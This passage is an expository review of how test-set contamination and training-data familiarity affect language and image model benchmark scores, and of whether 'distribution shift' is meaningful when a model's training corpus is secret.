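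$$\alpha_{\min} \approx \frac{2.49}{e\sqrt{m_{\text{eff}}}}, \qquad m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{1/m + 1/n}$$

An AUC of 0.68 corresponds to $e \approx 0.66$ if the scores are normally distributed. With 500 suspect questions and 500 clean ones, $m_{\text{eff}}$ is 250 and the smallest detectable leaked share, $\alpha_{\min}$, is about 24%. If a tenth of the benchmark had leaked, the test would miss it nearly three times out of four. With an AUC of 0.88, as on GSM8K, $\alpha_{\min}$ falls to about 9%.

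Even these figures are optimistic. When Shihab and colleagues used the formula to plan sample sizes, the tests fell short of the expected 80% in all nine set-ups that passed their checks. They also built a stricter method with a guaranteed lower limit on the leaked share, but it never reported a leak with 512 items. To confirm a leak of 10–20%, the method would have needed between 3,500 and 79,000 items in each group.

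How well a leak can be detected also depends on its type. Shihab and colleagues trained a small model on 200 reading questions, with four copies of each, and measured the gap between its loss on those questions and its loss on unseen ones. Exact copies produced a gap of 1.01 on their scale, paraphrases 0.70 and copies with shuffled words 0.44. When only the answers had leaked, the gap was −0.01, the same as for a model with no leak. An audit that finds no exact copies may therefore be weak evidence about whether answers leaked.

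An auditor usually can't even do this calculation for a closed model, because it requires items that were certainly in the training data and matching items that certainly weren't, and only the developer can identify them.

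## How far exposure to a test changes scores and rankings

Even if an auditor proved that a model had trained on part of a benchmark, a buyer would still need to know how many points the leak was worth, and whether a rival without that help would have ranked higher. Both depend on three numbers. Let $c$ be the share of test items the model saw in training, $a$ its accuracy on items it hasn't seen, and $b$ its accuracy on items it has. Then

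$$\text{score} = (1-c)\,a + c\,b = a + c\,(b - a)$$

If a model solves 60% of unseen items but saw 30% of the test in training and solves 95% of those items, it scores $0.7 \times 60 + 0.3 \times 95 = 70.5\%$. It then ranks above a model that saw none of the test and scores 65%, although it is five points worse on unseen items. It would rank higher if it had seen more than about one in seven of the test items ($5/35 \approx 14\%$).

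If both models saw the same 30% of the test and solve 95% of those questions, their ranking stays the same. The better model's score rises from 65% to 74.0%, but its lead shrinks from 5 points to 3.5, so an evaluator needs about twice as many questions to distinguish the lead from chance. Stronger models gain less from the same leak, and one that solves 90% of unseen questions would gain only 1.5 points.

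The formula assumes that the leaked items are no easier than the rest. For a closed model, outsiders know neither $c$ nor $b$, so researchers have estimated the gap $b - a$ in experiments. Their results range from no effect to more than 50 points.

### A second ImageNet test

The case that exposure to a test does little harm begins with image classifiers. By 2019, researchers had been tuning models on the same ImageNet test images for almost a decade, and much of the apparent progress might have applied only to those images. To find out, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a second test the same way in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They took 10,000 new photographs from Flickr, the original source, and had crowd workers check the labels under the original instructions.

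Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points. Recht and colleagues split the difference between a model's error on the old test, $L_S$, and on the new one, $L_{S'}$, into three parts:

$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'})$$

Here $L_D$ and $L_{D'}$ are the model's errors over the whole distributions behind the two tests. The first part is the effect of tuning models to the old images, the second is any difference in difficulty between the tests, and the third is chance in the sampling of the new images. With 10,000 images, chance accounts for at most about one point.

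To separate tuning from difficulty, they compared older models with newer ones. If tuning to the old images had produced the gains, the newest models should have lost the most on the new test. Instead, accuracy on the new test closely followed a line:

$$\text{new} = 1.11 \times \text{old} - 20.2$$

A model that scores 70% on the old test scores 57.5% on the new one, and a model that scores 80% on the old test scores 68.6%, so a ten-point lead grows to 11.1 points. The order of the models barely changed. When Recht and colleagues used only the easiest of their candidate photographs, accuracies returned almost exactly to their original levels, so the new images were probably just harder.

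This is strong evidence that people can reuse a test for years without spoiling its rankings, but weaker evidence about leaks, because $c$ was zero for all of these models. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) tested language models on reworded benchmark questions. Their rankings mostly held too, although the original scores may have overstated what the models could do.

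### Forgetting during long training

Language models may also forget leaked questions before training ends. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues trained models of up to 1.6 billion parameters on web text, and inserted questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks at random places (*How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, 2024). Some questions appeared 4 times, others up to 144 times, and 10,000 never appeared. The table gives accuracy for models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, the amount recommended by the Chinchilla rule.

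| Parameters | Unseen | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

These effects are large, but companies now train most models on far more text than the rule recommends. Meta trained Llama 3 70B on more than ten times the recommended amount. When Bordt and colleagues trained their smallest model on twice the recommended amount, 12 copies of each test question raised accuracy by 18 points. At 15 times the recommended amount, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. In another run, they put all the copies in one early stretch of training, then trained the model on fresh text totaling five times the recommended amount. Afterward, the model did no better on questions it had seen 144 times than on new ones.

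They repeated the test on a larger model, OLMo-7B, by inserting four copies of each of four benchmarks partway through its training. Accuracy rose by 17 points on average. After 13% of the remaining training, the gain had shrunk by 87%, leaving about two points on two of the benchmarks and no measurable gain on the other two.

Weight decay partly explains this. At every step, the usual training algorithm shrinks all the model's weights slightly, multiplying them by $1 - \gamma\lambda$, where $\gamma$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ the decay setting. After $T$ steps, a fraction $(1-\gamma\lambda)^T$ of an old update remains. With $\gamma = 0.0003$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, about 5% is left after 100,000 steps. The models in the experiments forgot even faster. From the settings of larger training runs, Bordt and colleagues estimate that OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the first 40% of its training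 data, and Llama 3 405B the first 10%.

For Llama 3, that leaves 90% of the data unaccounted for. In the experiments, models also best remembered the copies that were spread evenly through training, which is probably how a question that appears on many websites would be distributed. If a question leaks into post-training, little training follows that could make the model forget it. So although models do forget, leaks aren't safe to ignore. When Meta searched Llama 3's training data for test questions, it estimated that overlap might have added up to 8 points on the PiQA benchmark and up to 14 on HellaSwag.

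### The same practice for every model

Moritz Hardt and his colleagues defend rankings differently, by giving every model the same preparation before the test. They assume that models have had unequal preparation and that nobody can prevent this. They compare their approach to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers let everyone train at altitude instead of banning it.

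In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) studied 56 pretrained models with no post-training, ranging from 70 million to 70 billion parameters. For the same amount of computing, models from after November 2023 beat older ones by 7 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and by 19 points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. After the researchers trained every model on the same set of about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and the same 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K, the newer models' lead disappeared on both tests.

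The newer models' original lead could have come from either leaked questions or practice with that kind of question. To find out which, the researchers used two other tests, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag. The standard versions are scored by which complete answer the model assigns the highest probability, and the newer models had no lead on them. When the researchers presented the same questions with lettered options, as in MMLU, a lead of about the usual size appeared. Scoring MMLU by the probability of complete answers made the lead disappear there too. Memorised answers should have helped in both formats, so the lead came mainly from being better at multiple choice rather than from greater knowledge.

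Unequal practice had distorted the rankings badly. After equal training, the average model moved 7.7 places on GSM8K, and one moved 21.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied the method to 61 models of up to 14 billion parameters on 24 benchmarks. They measured how well two benchmarks agree with Kendall's tau, which compares the order of every pair of models:

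$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

The average rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Leaving ties aside, two benchmarks now put 88% of pairs in the same order, up from 76%.

This much practice could hide real differences between models, but it did not in one experiment. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) gave the same multiple-choice practice to two models, one pretrained on data filtered to remove hazardous biology and the other on unfiltered data. The filtered model still did much worse on a test of that knowledge.

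Choosing the practice material is a harder problem. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) found that a small maths model's accuracy on 500 competition problems varied by more than 16 points depending on which 1,000 examples it practised on. Their alternative uses reinforcement learning, first on just one solved example and then on the test questions without their answers. On the test questions, the model gets a reward when an attempt agrees with the majority of its attempts.

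With this method, specialised versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B lost nearly all of their 27-point average lead over the original model. Models trained on a stronger model's solutions kept a lead. Equal scores after practice don't prove equal reasoning, because the original model may have memorised answers in pretraining and the practice may have brought them out.

All this supports using benchmarks to compare models that an evaluator can retrain. It doesn't support relying on published scores, which come from models with unequal practice on the tested tasks. Retraining can also be difficult because some companies don't make it easy for outsiders to fine-tune their models, and many benchmarks no longer come with training data. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt also accept that the method measures a model's potential. A customer who uses a model as sold needs to know how well it works now.

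### New grade-school problems

GSM1k is an early example of the opposite case, that exposure seriously distorts scores. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write 1,205 new problems that matched GSM8K in style, number of steps and size of answers. The match was close. Annotators shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would have given 20%. Two models with training data from before GSM8K did about equally well on both sets.

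Some later models scored lower on the new problems than on GSM8K. The largest drop was 8 points, about twice the Hoeffding margin for a test of this size. Microsoft's Phi models and most of Mistral's did worse on the new problems at almost every size. Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's text also tended to drop more, with a rank correlation of 0.6, which makes memorisation a likely cause, though not the only one.

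Even these models did more than recite answers. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on the new problems but still solved more than half of them. The leading models of the time, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, lost little or nothing. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and Zhang, Da and colleagues doubt that the company had cleaned the data for that model alone. More likely, the model had also seen the old problems but could solve new ones about as well. In the mixture formula, $a$ was almost as high as $b$. All of these models are long out of date, and the best already scored over 95% on GSM8K in mid-2024.

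### From one copy to 3,162

Comparing old and new questions does not show how many copies of a test leaked into the training data. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) controlled this by pretraining a separate model for each number of copies. They used five model sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters, and added between zero and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which has 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. Their models had to write out a solution, whereas those in Bordt and colleagues' experiments only had to rate short answers.

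With up to 10 copies, the models solved almost nothing, as without a leak. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped close to the maximum. The loss on the test's solutions responded much sooner. For each dose, the researchers fitted a curve to the loss as computing $C$ increased:

$$\text{loss}(C) = E + C_0\,C^{-\alpha}$$

The first term, $E$, is the floor that the loss would approach with unlimited computing power. The estimate for clean text was 3.594, and almost every model with even a single copy of the test in its training data had a loss below that. A loss of 3.594 means that the model typically gives the right next token a probability of about 2.7%, since $e^{-3.594} \approx 0.027$. With 316 copies, the floor fell to 0.0347, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 97%.

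Training on one copy of the test lowered the loss below the estimated floor for unlimited compute on clean text. But that floor is extrapolated from five very small models, and the lower loss didn't help them solve the problems. A leak may therefore be detectable from the loss without raising the score.

At high doses, the scores rose a lot but the models had learned very little mathematics. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or, separately, changed the numbers, accuracy fell to 0.04% or less at every dose they reported. High randomness in choosing each token also hurt memorised solutions most, because one wrong token can lead the model away from the text it has stored. Raising the sampling temperature, which controls this randomness, from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of models trained on few copies of the test and cut those of heavily exposed models by a factor of up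 to 40.

Fine-tuning on MATH's official training problems lowered the test loss for models trained on fewer than 10 copies of the test, made no difference at 10 copies, and raised the loss above that. In most cases, the exposed models improved on problems with changed numbers but also forgot solutions they had memorized, and the forgetting had the larger effect. A developer who saw only the test results could think the extra training had damaged the model.

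### Semantic duplicates

Rewording kept these small models from using what they had memorized, but larger models can benefit from training text that shares no wording with the test. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization*, looked for semantic duplicates of test problems in the open training data of Olmo 3. For example, one problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, is to write a function that flattens a nested list. The test's solution keeps a stack of unfinished lists. The training data contained a function that does the same job by calling itself on each inner list, so a search for matching runs of words would probably miss it.

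They searched 1% of the pretraining data and all of the post-training data, about 260 gigabytes of text. A program ranked passages by similarity of meaning, and a language model judged whether the closest ones posed the same problem. A stronger model rechecked the positive cases, and people checked a sample of 190. Every MBPP problem had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. The reinforcement learning data also contained exact copies of 70% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which Olmo 3's developers had reported a score.

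The researchers trained the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on either exact copies or inexact duplicates of half of a test, then scored it on both halves and on a related test. The MuSR benchmark consists of reasoning problems set in long stories, such as murder mysteries. The duplicates in the table are regenerated stories for MuSR, rewritten exercises for MBPP and paraphrases for ZebraLogic.

| Test | Extra training | Trained half | Other half | Related test |
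|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | None | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| MuSR | Exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| MuSR | Semantic duplicates | 85.8% | 86.2% | 29.3% |
| MBPP | None | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| MBPP | Exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| MBPP | Semantic duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |
| ZebraLogic | None | – | 36.9% | 50.1% |
| ZebraLogic | Exact copies | 48.4% | 43.4% | 49.5% |
| ZebraLogic | Semantic duplicates | 39.2% | 36.2% | 49.3% |

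On MuSR, the model improved by about 20 points even on questions with no copy or duplicate in the training set, but it did not improve on the related test. The other results are less clear. Duplicates barely helped on ZebraLogic, and one heavily altered set lowered the score to 28%. On MBPP, the seven-point gain on the other half could be due to chance. The worked answers used in this training came from Claude Opus 4.5, so imitating a stronger model may explain part of the gains.

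In a second experiment, Spiesberger and colleagues used a more realistic amount of test data. They trained three models of seven to nine billion parameters on 10,000 ordinary post-training examples, after replacing 500 of them with four duplicates of each question in half of MuSR. Accuracy on that half was 13 to 17 points higher than after training without the duplicates, and accuracy on the other half was 10 to 11 points higher.

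The experiment used four duplicates per question in 10,000 examples, the rate the researchers had estimated for MBPP. Short Python exercises like MBPP's are common on the web, but the researchers found no duplicates of MuSR in Olmo 3's data. The experiment therefore shows what would happen if problems like MuSR's were as common as those in MBPP. For an unusual test, the effect of naturally occurring duplicates could be close to zero.

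### Which gains a score should count

A model can gain from exposure by memorising an item, by practising a type of question, or by learning a skill. A memorised item helps only with that item, so the gain disappears when someone changes the numbers, as it did in the MATH experiment. Practice helps with new questions from the same test but not with a different test of the same ability, which is what the MuSR gains look like. A skill carries over to other tests. The 12-point rise on HumanEval, the programming test related to MBPP, may be an example, though it is the only such example in the table and is barely beyond chance.

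For almost any purpose, scores shouldn't include credit for memorised items, since few users will ask exactly those questions. It is harder to decide whether gains from practice on similar questions should count. Scores on an ordinary held-out test include those gains. The 86% on MuSR's other half is a fair estimate of how the model would do on more MuSR questions, but it is misleading as a measure of reasoning in general.

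Whether to count gains from practice depends on what the user needs the score for. A company whose staff mostly ask for short Python functions should count a model's gains from practice on such functions, because its staff get the full benefit. A government that wants to know whether a model could solve an unfamiliar scientific problem should not count those gains. Practice on multiple-choice questions is of little use to either, because people rarely ask questions in that format.

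Spiesberger and colleagues consider the objection that developers may train on every common task, so users would hardly care whether the model generalises far. They accept that this could be a reasonable way to build a useful product, but argue that developers should then say that their scores measure coverage of known tasks, which may not be the same as the ability to handle new ones. Their argument seems right, and it matters most for claims about future abilities, because nobody can list the relevant tasks in advance.

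Developers mostly check their training data for the test items themselves. *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026) checked about six million training examples for overlap with its benchmarks, but explicitly does not count a related task as a leak. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) also looked for paraphrases, comparing 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items by exact wording, near-copies and meaning. Neither check would remove practice on similar tasks. Some researchers add such practice deliberately, as in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), which kept only the pretraining text most similar to benchmark questions.

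### From small experiments to frontier models

Most of the controlled evidence comes from models far smaller than the ones people now buy. The largest models had 344 million parameters in the MATH experiments, 1.6 billion in the main forgetting experiments, and nine billion in the work on semantic duplicates. Model size also has several effects, some of which counteract others.

Larger models learn more from each copy of a test in their training data. When Bordt and colleagues trained models of different sizes on seven billion tokens each, four copies raised accuracy by 5 points in a model with 124 million parameters and by 20 points in one with 1.6 billion. But larger models usually train on more text, so each copy makes up a smaller share of it. For the largest model trained on copies of the MATH test, 100 copies made up about 2% of the training text. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens,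 the same share would take more than 200,000 copies. A frontier model might need far fewer to memorise the test, but nobody has tested this.

Stronger models also have less to gain from having seen a test, because they can solve more of the problems without help. The small MATH models could solve almost none, so their failure on reworded problems shows little about a model that can solve the problems and has also memorized them. The GSM1k results for the leading models of 2024 suggest that memorization eventually becomes unimportant on an easy test as models become more skilled. On harder programming tests, dropping suspicious tasks reduced Claude Mythos Preview's much larger lead over an older model by at most 3.5 points.

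Memorised items therefore seem to add a few points to frontier models' scores, at least on the tests that developers have checked. That is too little to explain progress between generations, but enough to reverse the ranking of two models that are three points apart. Practice could raise scores much more, and outsiders can't measure its effect well unless they can access the training data or fine-tune the model. Spiesberger and colleagues expect duplicates to be more common in frontier models' training data than in Olmo 3's, because the corpora are bigger and developers now often use synthetic data, including many deliberate rephrasings.

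## Whether "distribution shift" has a meaning when the training distribution is unknown

Practice on one type of question makes a model's score most misleading for people who want to know how it will handle cases unlike its training data, which researchers call out-of-distribution cases. Textbooks define every kind of distribution shift by comparing new data with the training data, so an outsider who can't see the training data has only one of the two datasets needed. Researchers disagree about whether "distribution shift" means anything when the training data is unknown. The dispute began with image classifiers, whose training data everyone knew.

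### Effective robustness

Nearly every image classifier loses accuracy when the test images come from a new source, and classifiers that do better on the original images usually do better on the new ones too. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, asked whether any model did better on the new images than its accuracy on the original ones would predict. In their example, one model scores 80% on the original test and 75% on the shifted one, while another scores 90% and 76%. The second model is more accurate on both tests but loses 14 points, compared with five for the first.

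Their measure, effective robustness, is a model's accuracy under the shift minus the accuracy that its original score predicts:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

Here $\text{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the original test, $\text{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the shifted test, and $\beta$ is a line fitted to ordinary reference models. The line that Recht and colleagues found for their second ImageNet test, $1.11 \times \text{old} - 20.2$, can serve as an example. It predicts 68.6% for the 80% model and 79.7% for the 90% model. The 80% model therefore has an effective robustness of $75 - 68.6 = 6.4$ points, and the 90% model has $76 - 79.7 = -3.7$. (Taori and colleagues fit the line after converting each accuracy $x$ to $\ln(x/(1-x))$, called its logit.)

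They tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. On unaltered images from new sources, most techniques for making models robust left them on the line. Larger and more varied training sets sometimes helped slightly. One model trained on 11,000 image classes was 2.1 points above the line, and another trained on 300 million images was 0.23 points below it.

### CLIP and the choice of original test

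*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million images and their captions from the web. CLIP classifies a picture by finding the caption that fits it best, such as "a photo of a banana", so it can be tested on ImageNet without being trained on it. The paper reports that CLIP shrank the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on seven shifted tests by up to 75%.

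That was a large improvement on earlier models, but it cast doubt on the measure. Effective robustness assumes that the original test resembles the training data. This is true of a model trained on ImageNet's photographs, but CLIP was trained on web images, which include sketches, paintings and cartoons. A test made of sketches may have been no more of a shift for CLIP than ImageNet was.

OpenAI searched CLIP's training data for copies of images from 35 test sets. The median overlap was 2.2%, and overlap rarely changed a score by more than 0.1 points. This is good evidence that copied images did not produce the result, but other sketches in the same style could still have helped. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) points out that OpenAI did not release the data, so outsiders could not look for such sketches.

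OpenAI could also say with some confidence which images were unfamiliar to CLIP. It found almost no images in the training data like those in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. CLIP scored 88% on MNIST, worse than a simple statistical model working directly from the pixels.

Later experiments traced CLIP's robustness to its data. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) applied CLIP's training method to captioned ImageNet pictures. The resulting models were no more robust than ordinary classifiers trained on the same pictures.

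*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed that the choice of original test can change which models look more robust. It compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million captioned images. The YFCC models looked more robust when ImageNet was the original test, and the ImageNet models looked more robust when the original test was drawn from YFCC. Each group scored relatively poorly on the other group's test, so the accuracy predicted from that test for the shifted data was low, and the group easily exceeded it.

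Their solution is to predict from both original scores, $x$ and $y$, at once:

$$\text{logit}\,\beta(x, y) = w_x\,\text{logit}(x) + w_y\,\text{logit}(y) + b$$

This replaces the line with a plane. They also compared ImageNet models with models trained on part of LAION, a public collection of web images and captions. The LAION models' average effective robustness was 5.96 points with ImageNet as the only original test and 0.00 with both tests. On ImageNet-R, a test of drawings, sculptures and other renditions, using both tests raised the share of variation in accuracy that the prediction explained from 21.6% to 98.2%.

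An effective robustness of zero means only that the LAION models' accuracy on drawings is about what one would expect from their performance on data like their own. They are still much better at recognising drawings than ImageNet models, so they are the better choice for sorting them. Calculating effective robustness requires a test that matches each model's training data, so the method doesn't work for models with private data, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge.

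### Taking a visual style out of the training data

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues restored the old contrast by controlling the training data (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024). They labelled thousands of images as photographs, renditions (such as sketches, paintings and clip art) or ambiguous, and trained classifiers to sort about 200 million LAION images. They set the classifiers to at least 98% precision on a validation set and kept only the images classified as photographs or renditions, which left 57 million photographs and 16 million renditions. They also cleaned the standard test sets, several of which mixed the two.

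They then trained CLIP models from scratch on different sets of 57 million images. The table gives accuracy on the cleaned tests.

| Training images | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

The model lost more than half of its accuracy on renditions when its training data contained none, while its accuracy on photographs hardly changed. The relative loss was about the same for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images. Earlier work removed near-copies of test images from LAION and found that CLIP still did well, but at least 6.4% of the remaining images were renditions.

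This is the clearest evidence that familiar styles, rather than copied images, explain much of CLIP's success. The 17.8% accuracy is still far better than guessing, so the model had learned something from photographs that also helped with drawings. Some of that accuracy may come from renditions left in the training data, though, because at 98% precision about a million of the 57 million images may not have been pure photographs.

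### Splitting a test by what the model already knows

Removing a style from the training data requires access to that data and the money to retrain the model. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) split the test data instead. They used DomainBed, a group of datasets for which researchers train a model on some styles or places and test it on another. Using a CLIP model trained on LAION, they measured how closely the model's representation of each image matched its representation of the correct label, with a maximum score of 1. Images scoring 0.21 to 0.40 went into the "in-pretraining" part and those scoring 0.15 to 0.21 into the "out-of-pretraining" part. They discarded images below 0.15, because too many were mislabeled, and above 0.40, because the label often appeared as text in the image.

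After further training, the best single method scored 84.7% on the in-pretraining part and 57.1% on the out-of-pretraining part. These names are misleading, because the split depends on how well the model had matched the image to its label, not on whether the corpus contained anything similar. When Teterwak and colleagues looked up the most similar image in LAION, they found that similarity predicted accuracy only weakly.

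The out-of-pretraining images are also harder in themselves. A model trained on images from the test style fell from 91.0% to 75.8% between the two parts, so this difficulty accounts for about 15 points of the best method's 28-point drop. The other 12 are better evidence that the methods rely on what pretraining taught the model. An outsider can use this split on any model with downloadable weights, even if its corpus is secret, but only to learn where the model was weak before further training.

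### Distortions that are rare on the web

Researchers used to test ImageNet models by blurring the pictures or adding noise, because the training photographs were mostly clean. Web collections contain plenty of blurred and noisy pictures, so *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) introduces six stranger distortions. One rebuilds a picture as a mosaic of other photographs, another covers it with small patches cut from other images, and a third redraws it in short, bent vertical lines. Each distortion comes in five strengths, and the model must sort the pictures into 16 classes, such as dogs and boats.

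Li and colleagues compared the visual features of their test images with those of LAION to check that the distortions were unusual. On a standard measure of distance between sets of images, their test was about 70 from LAION, and the older test of blur and noise was about 40. They also treat lower accuracy as a sign that a test is further from the training data. This is circular if the aim is to learn how models cope with unfamiliar images, since a test can be hard for other reasons.

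They did rule out the possibility that the distortions had destroyed the information needed to answer. Training one model on more than 336,000 distorted pictures raised its accuracy from 24.6% to 67.4% on the patches and from 51.2% to 93.6% on the vertical lines.

The best of the 58 models tested scored 67.5% without such training, while the best of 19 human volunteers scored 55.2% and the average volunteer 47.0%. Models did especially well when something covered most of the object, probably by using what remained of the background. These models did better than people on rare distortions, whereas the photograph-only CLIP model did badly on ordinary drawings. An evaluator told only that both kinds of image were "out-of-distribution" would not have known which to worry about.

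### Rare languages and rare words

Outside researchers cannot remove a style of text from a leading language model's training corpus, so they look for material that is rare in public sources. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) poses the same 80 programming problems in mainstream languages and in five deliberately odd ones. These include Brainfuck, which has eight commands, and Whitespace, whose programs consist of spaces, tabs and line breaks. On GitHub, the main public site for sharing code, the five are from 340 to more than 60,000 times rarer than Python.

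Models solved 100% of the problems in mainstream languages and at most 11.2% in unusual ones. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised the score by only 0.8 points. The benchmark came out in March 2026, and newer models may do much better.

GitHub is a reasonable guide to which languages a model has seen least, though it isn't anyone's whole training corpus. But Brainfuck is also hard for people who know it well, so the 89-point gap reflects difficulty as well as rarity. The types of error help to separate the two. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the two less rare languages, most failures were logic errors. In the three rarest, most were programs that would not compile, which suggests that the models did not know those languages well enough to write valid code.

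When the training corpus is known, researchers can count exactly how often each word appears in it. *LongTail-Swap* (2025) did this for small models trained on 10 million or 100 million words. One of its tasks compares a sentence that uses a rare word sensibly with one that doesn't. Putting a training sentence containing the word before both sentences raised the scores of almost all the models on words that had appeared fewer than eight times in training. The models had already trained on that sentence but hadn't learned enough about the word from it. With more common words, the extra sentence usually lowered scores.

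### Familiar puzzles with changed answers

Another way to make a task unfamiliar is to change the rules of a well-known one. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) did this with 25 classic puzzles, writing 149 variants that look like the originals but have different answers. The best of the 11 models tested were nearly perfect on the originals and much worse on the variants. A common mistake was to give the solution to the original puzzle.

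Disguising a game without changing its rules seems to lower performance less. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) tested models on tic-tac-toe with its name removed and X and O replaced by B and W, and on a version recast as a magic square. The models played about as well as before, and their written reasoning showed that they often recognised the game. They also made mistakes in ordinary tic-tac-toe, which must have appeared many times in their training data, so familiarity with a game does not guarantee that a model plays it well.

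These results are compatible. Recognising a disguised game of tic-tac-toe helps the model because everything it knows about the game still applies, but recognising a classic puzzle misleads it when someone has changed the answer.

How well a model copes with new rules also depends on whether it is told them. *Witness* (2026) uses puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules by trying things. Claude Opus 5 solved every level of every game when it was given a written card with the true rules. Without the card, its main difficulty was discovering them. An evaluator who reports only that a model fails at unfamiliar games doesn't show whether it failed to discover the rules or failed to apply them, which matters to anyone who can put the rules in the prompt.

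### Text from after the cutoff

A difference in dates is the easiest kind to establish from outside, but it is hard to interpret. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) tested nine models on puzzles posted in 2020 or earlier and on 56 of the newest puzzles. All nine did worse on the new ones. The table shows five of the models, with the largest drops first.

| Model | 2020 or earlier | Newest | Stated cutoff after the newest puzzles? |
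|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 56.5% | 32.0% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.9% | 36.5% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 49.7% | 33.9% | Yes |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 76.7% | 66.7% | No |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | 60.7% | Yes |

There are so few new puzzles that only the three largest drops are more than twice their standard error. Two of those three are for models whose developers state a training cutoff later than the puzzles, so those models could have seen them. The scores may have dropped because the newer puzzles are harder. Without the cutoffs, the table would look like good evidence that models fail on unseen material.

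*Test of Time* (2025) found no consistent drop in accuracy after the models' cutoffs when it tested reasoning models on mathematics and physics questions generated from research papers that appeared over 26 months. A cutoff is also less sharp than a single date implies, since *LLMLagBench* found several partial cutoffs within one model.

A model's performance can vary with the date of a text even when the text is from well before the training cutoff. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, sorted test questions by year and gave them to two versions of GPT-5.6. Both versions did better on later years when answering questions about news articles from 2007 to 2020, but worse on later years when predicting which papers a scientific article cites.

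Thomas and colleagues also trained small models on web text from a single year and tested them on other years. To allow for some years being harder to predict than others, they subtracted the loss of a model trained on the test year itself:

$$\Delta L(s, t) = L(s, t) - L(t, t)$$

Here $L(s, t)$ is the loss of a model trained on text from year $s$ and tested on text from year $t$. The difference grew with the number of years between training and test, and it grew faster when the training text was older than the test text, as it normally is for a deployed model. Part of the drift came from changes in how the main public web archive collected pages rather than changes in how people write.

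They tried to predict the following year's accuracy for 19 open models across 12 datasets, which required no access to a corpus. Using only the latest year's score instead of the average of all earlier years cut the typical error by about a third. An evaluator who has dated questions should therefore report scores by date and not use a ten-year average to predict next year's performance.

### Dropping the term, keeping it or replacing it

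Suppose an accountancy firm tests a model whose training data is secret. The model correctly answers 90% of questions about tax rules that have been in place for years, but only 70% of questions about rules that changed last month. Should the firm say that the model fails out of distribution?

One position is that the term is obsolete for web-trained models. A corpus of trillions of words contains a little of almost everything, so it's unclear what falls outside it. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) calls the boundary blurry for this reason. *From Approximation to Emergence* adds that a language model's target distribution includes users' goals, the form of the interaction and the scoring rule, and that the data a deployed model receives depends partly on its own behaviour. Both works keep the term, but someone who extended their arguments fully would abandon it.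 The firm could then still report its two scores and keep monitoring the model, but it couldn't attribute the drop in score to the training data.

The experiments on images count against this position. CLIP's huge training corpus contained almost no images like those in MNIST, and CLIP did badly on MNIST. Removing drawings from the training data halved accuracy on drawings. Web-trained models do have gaps in their training, even if outsiders can't see where they are.

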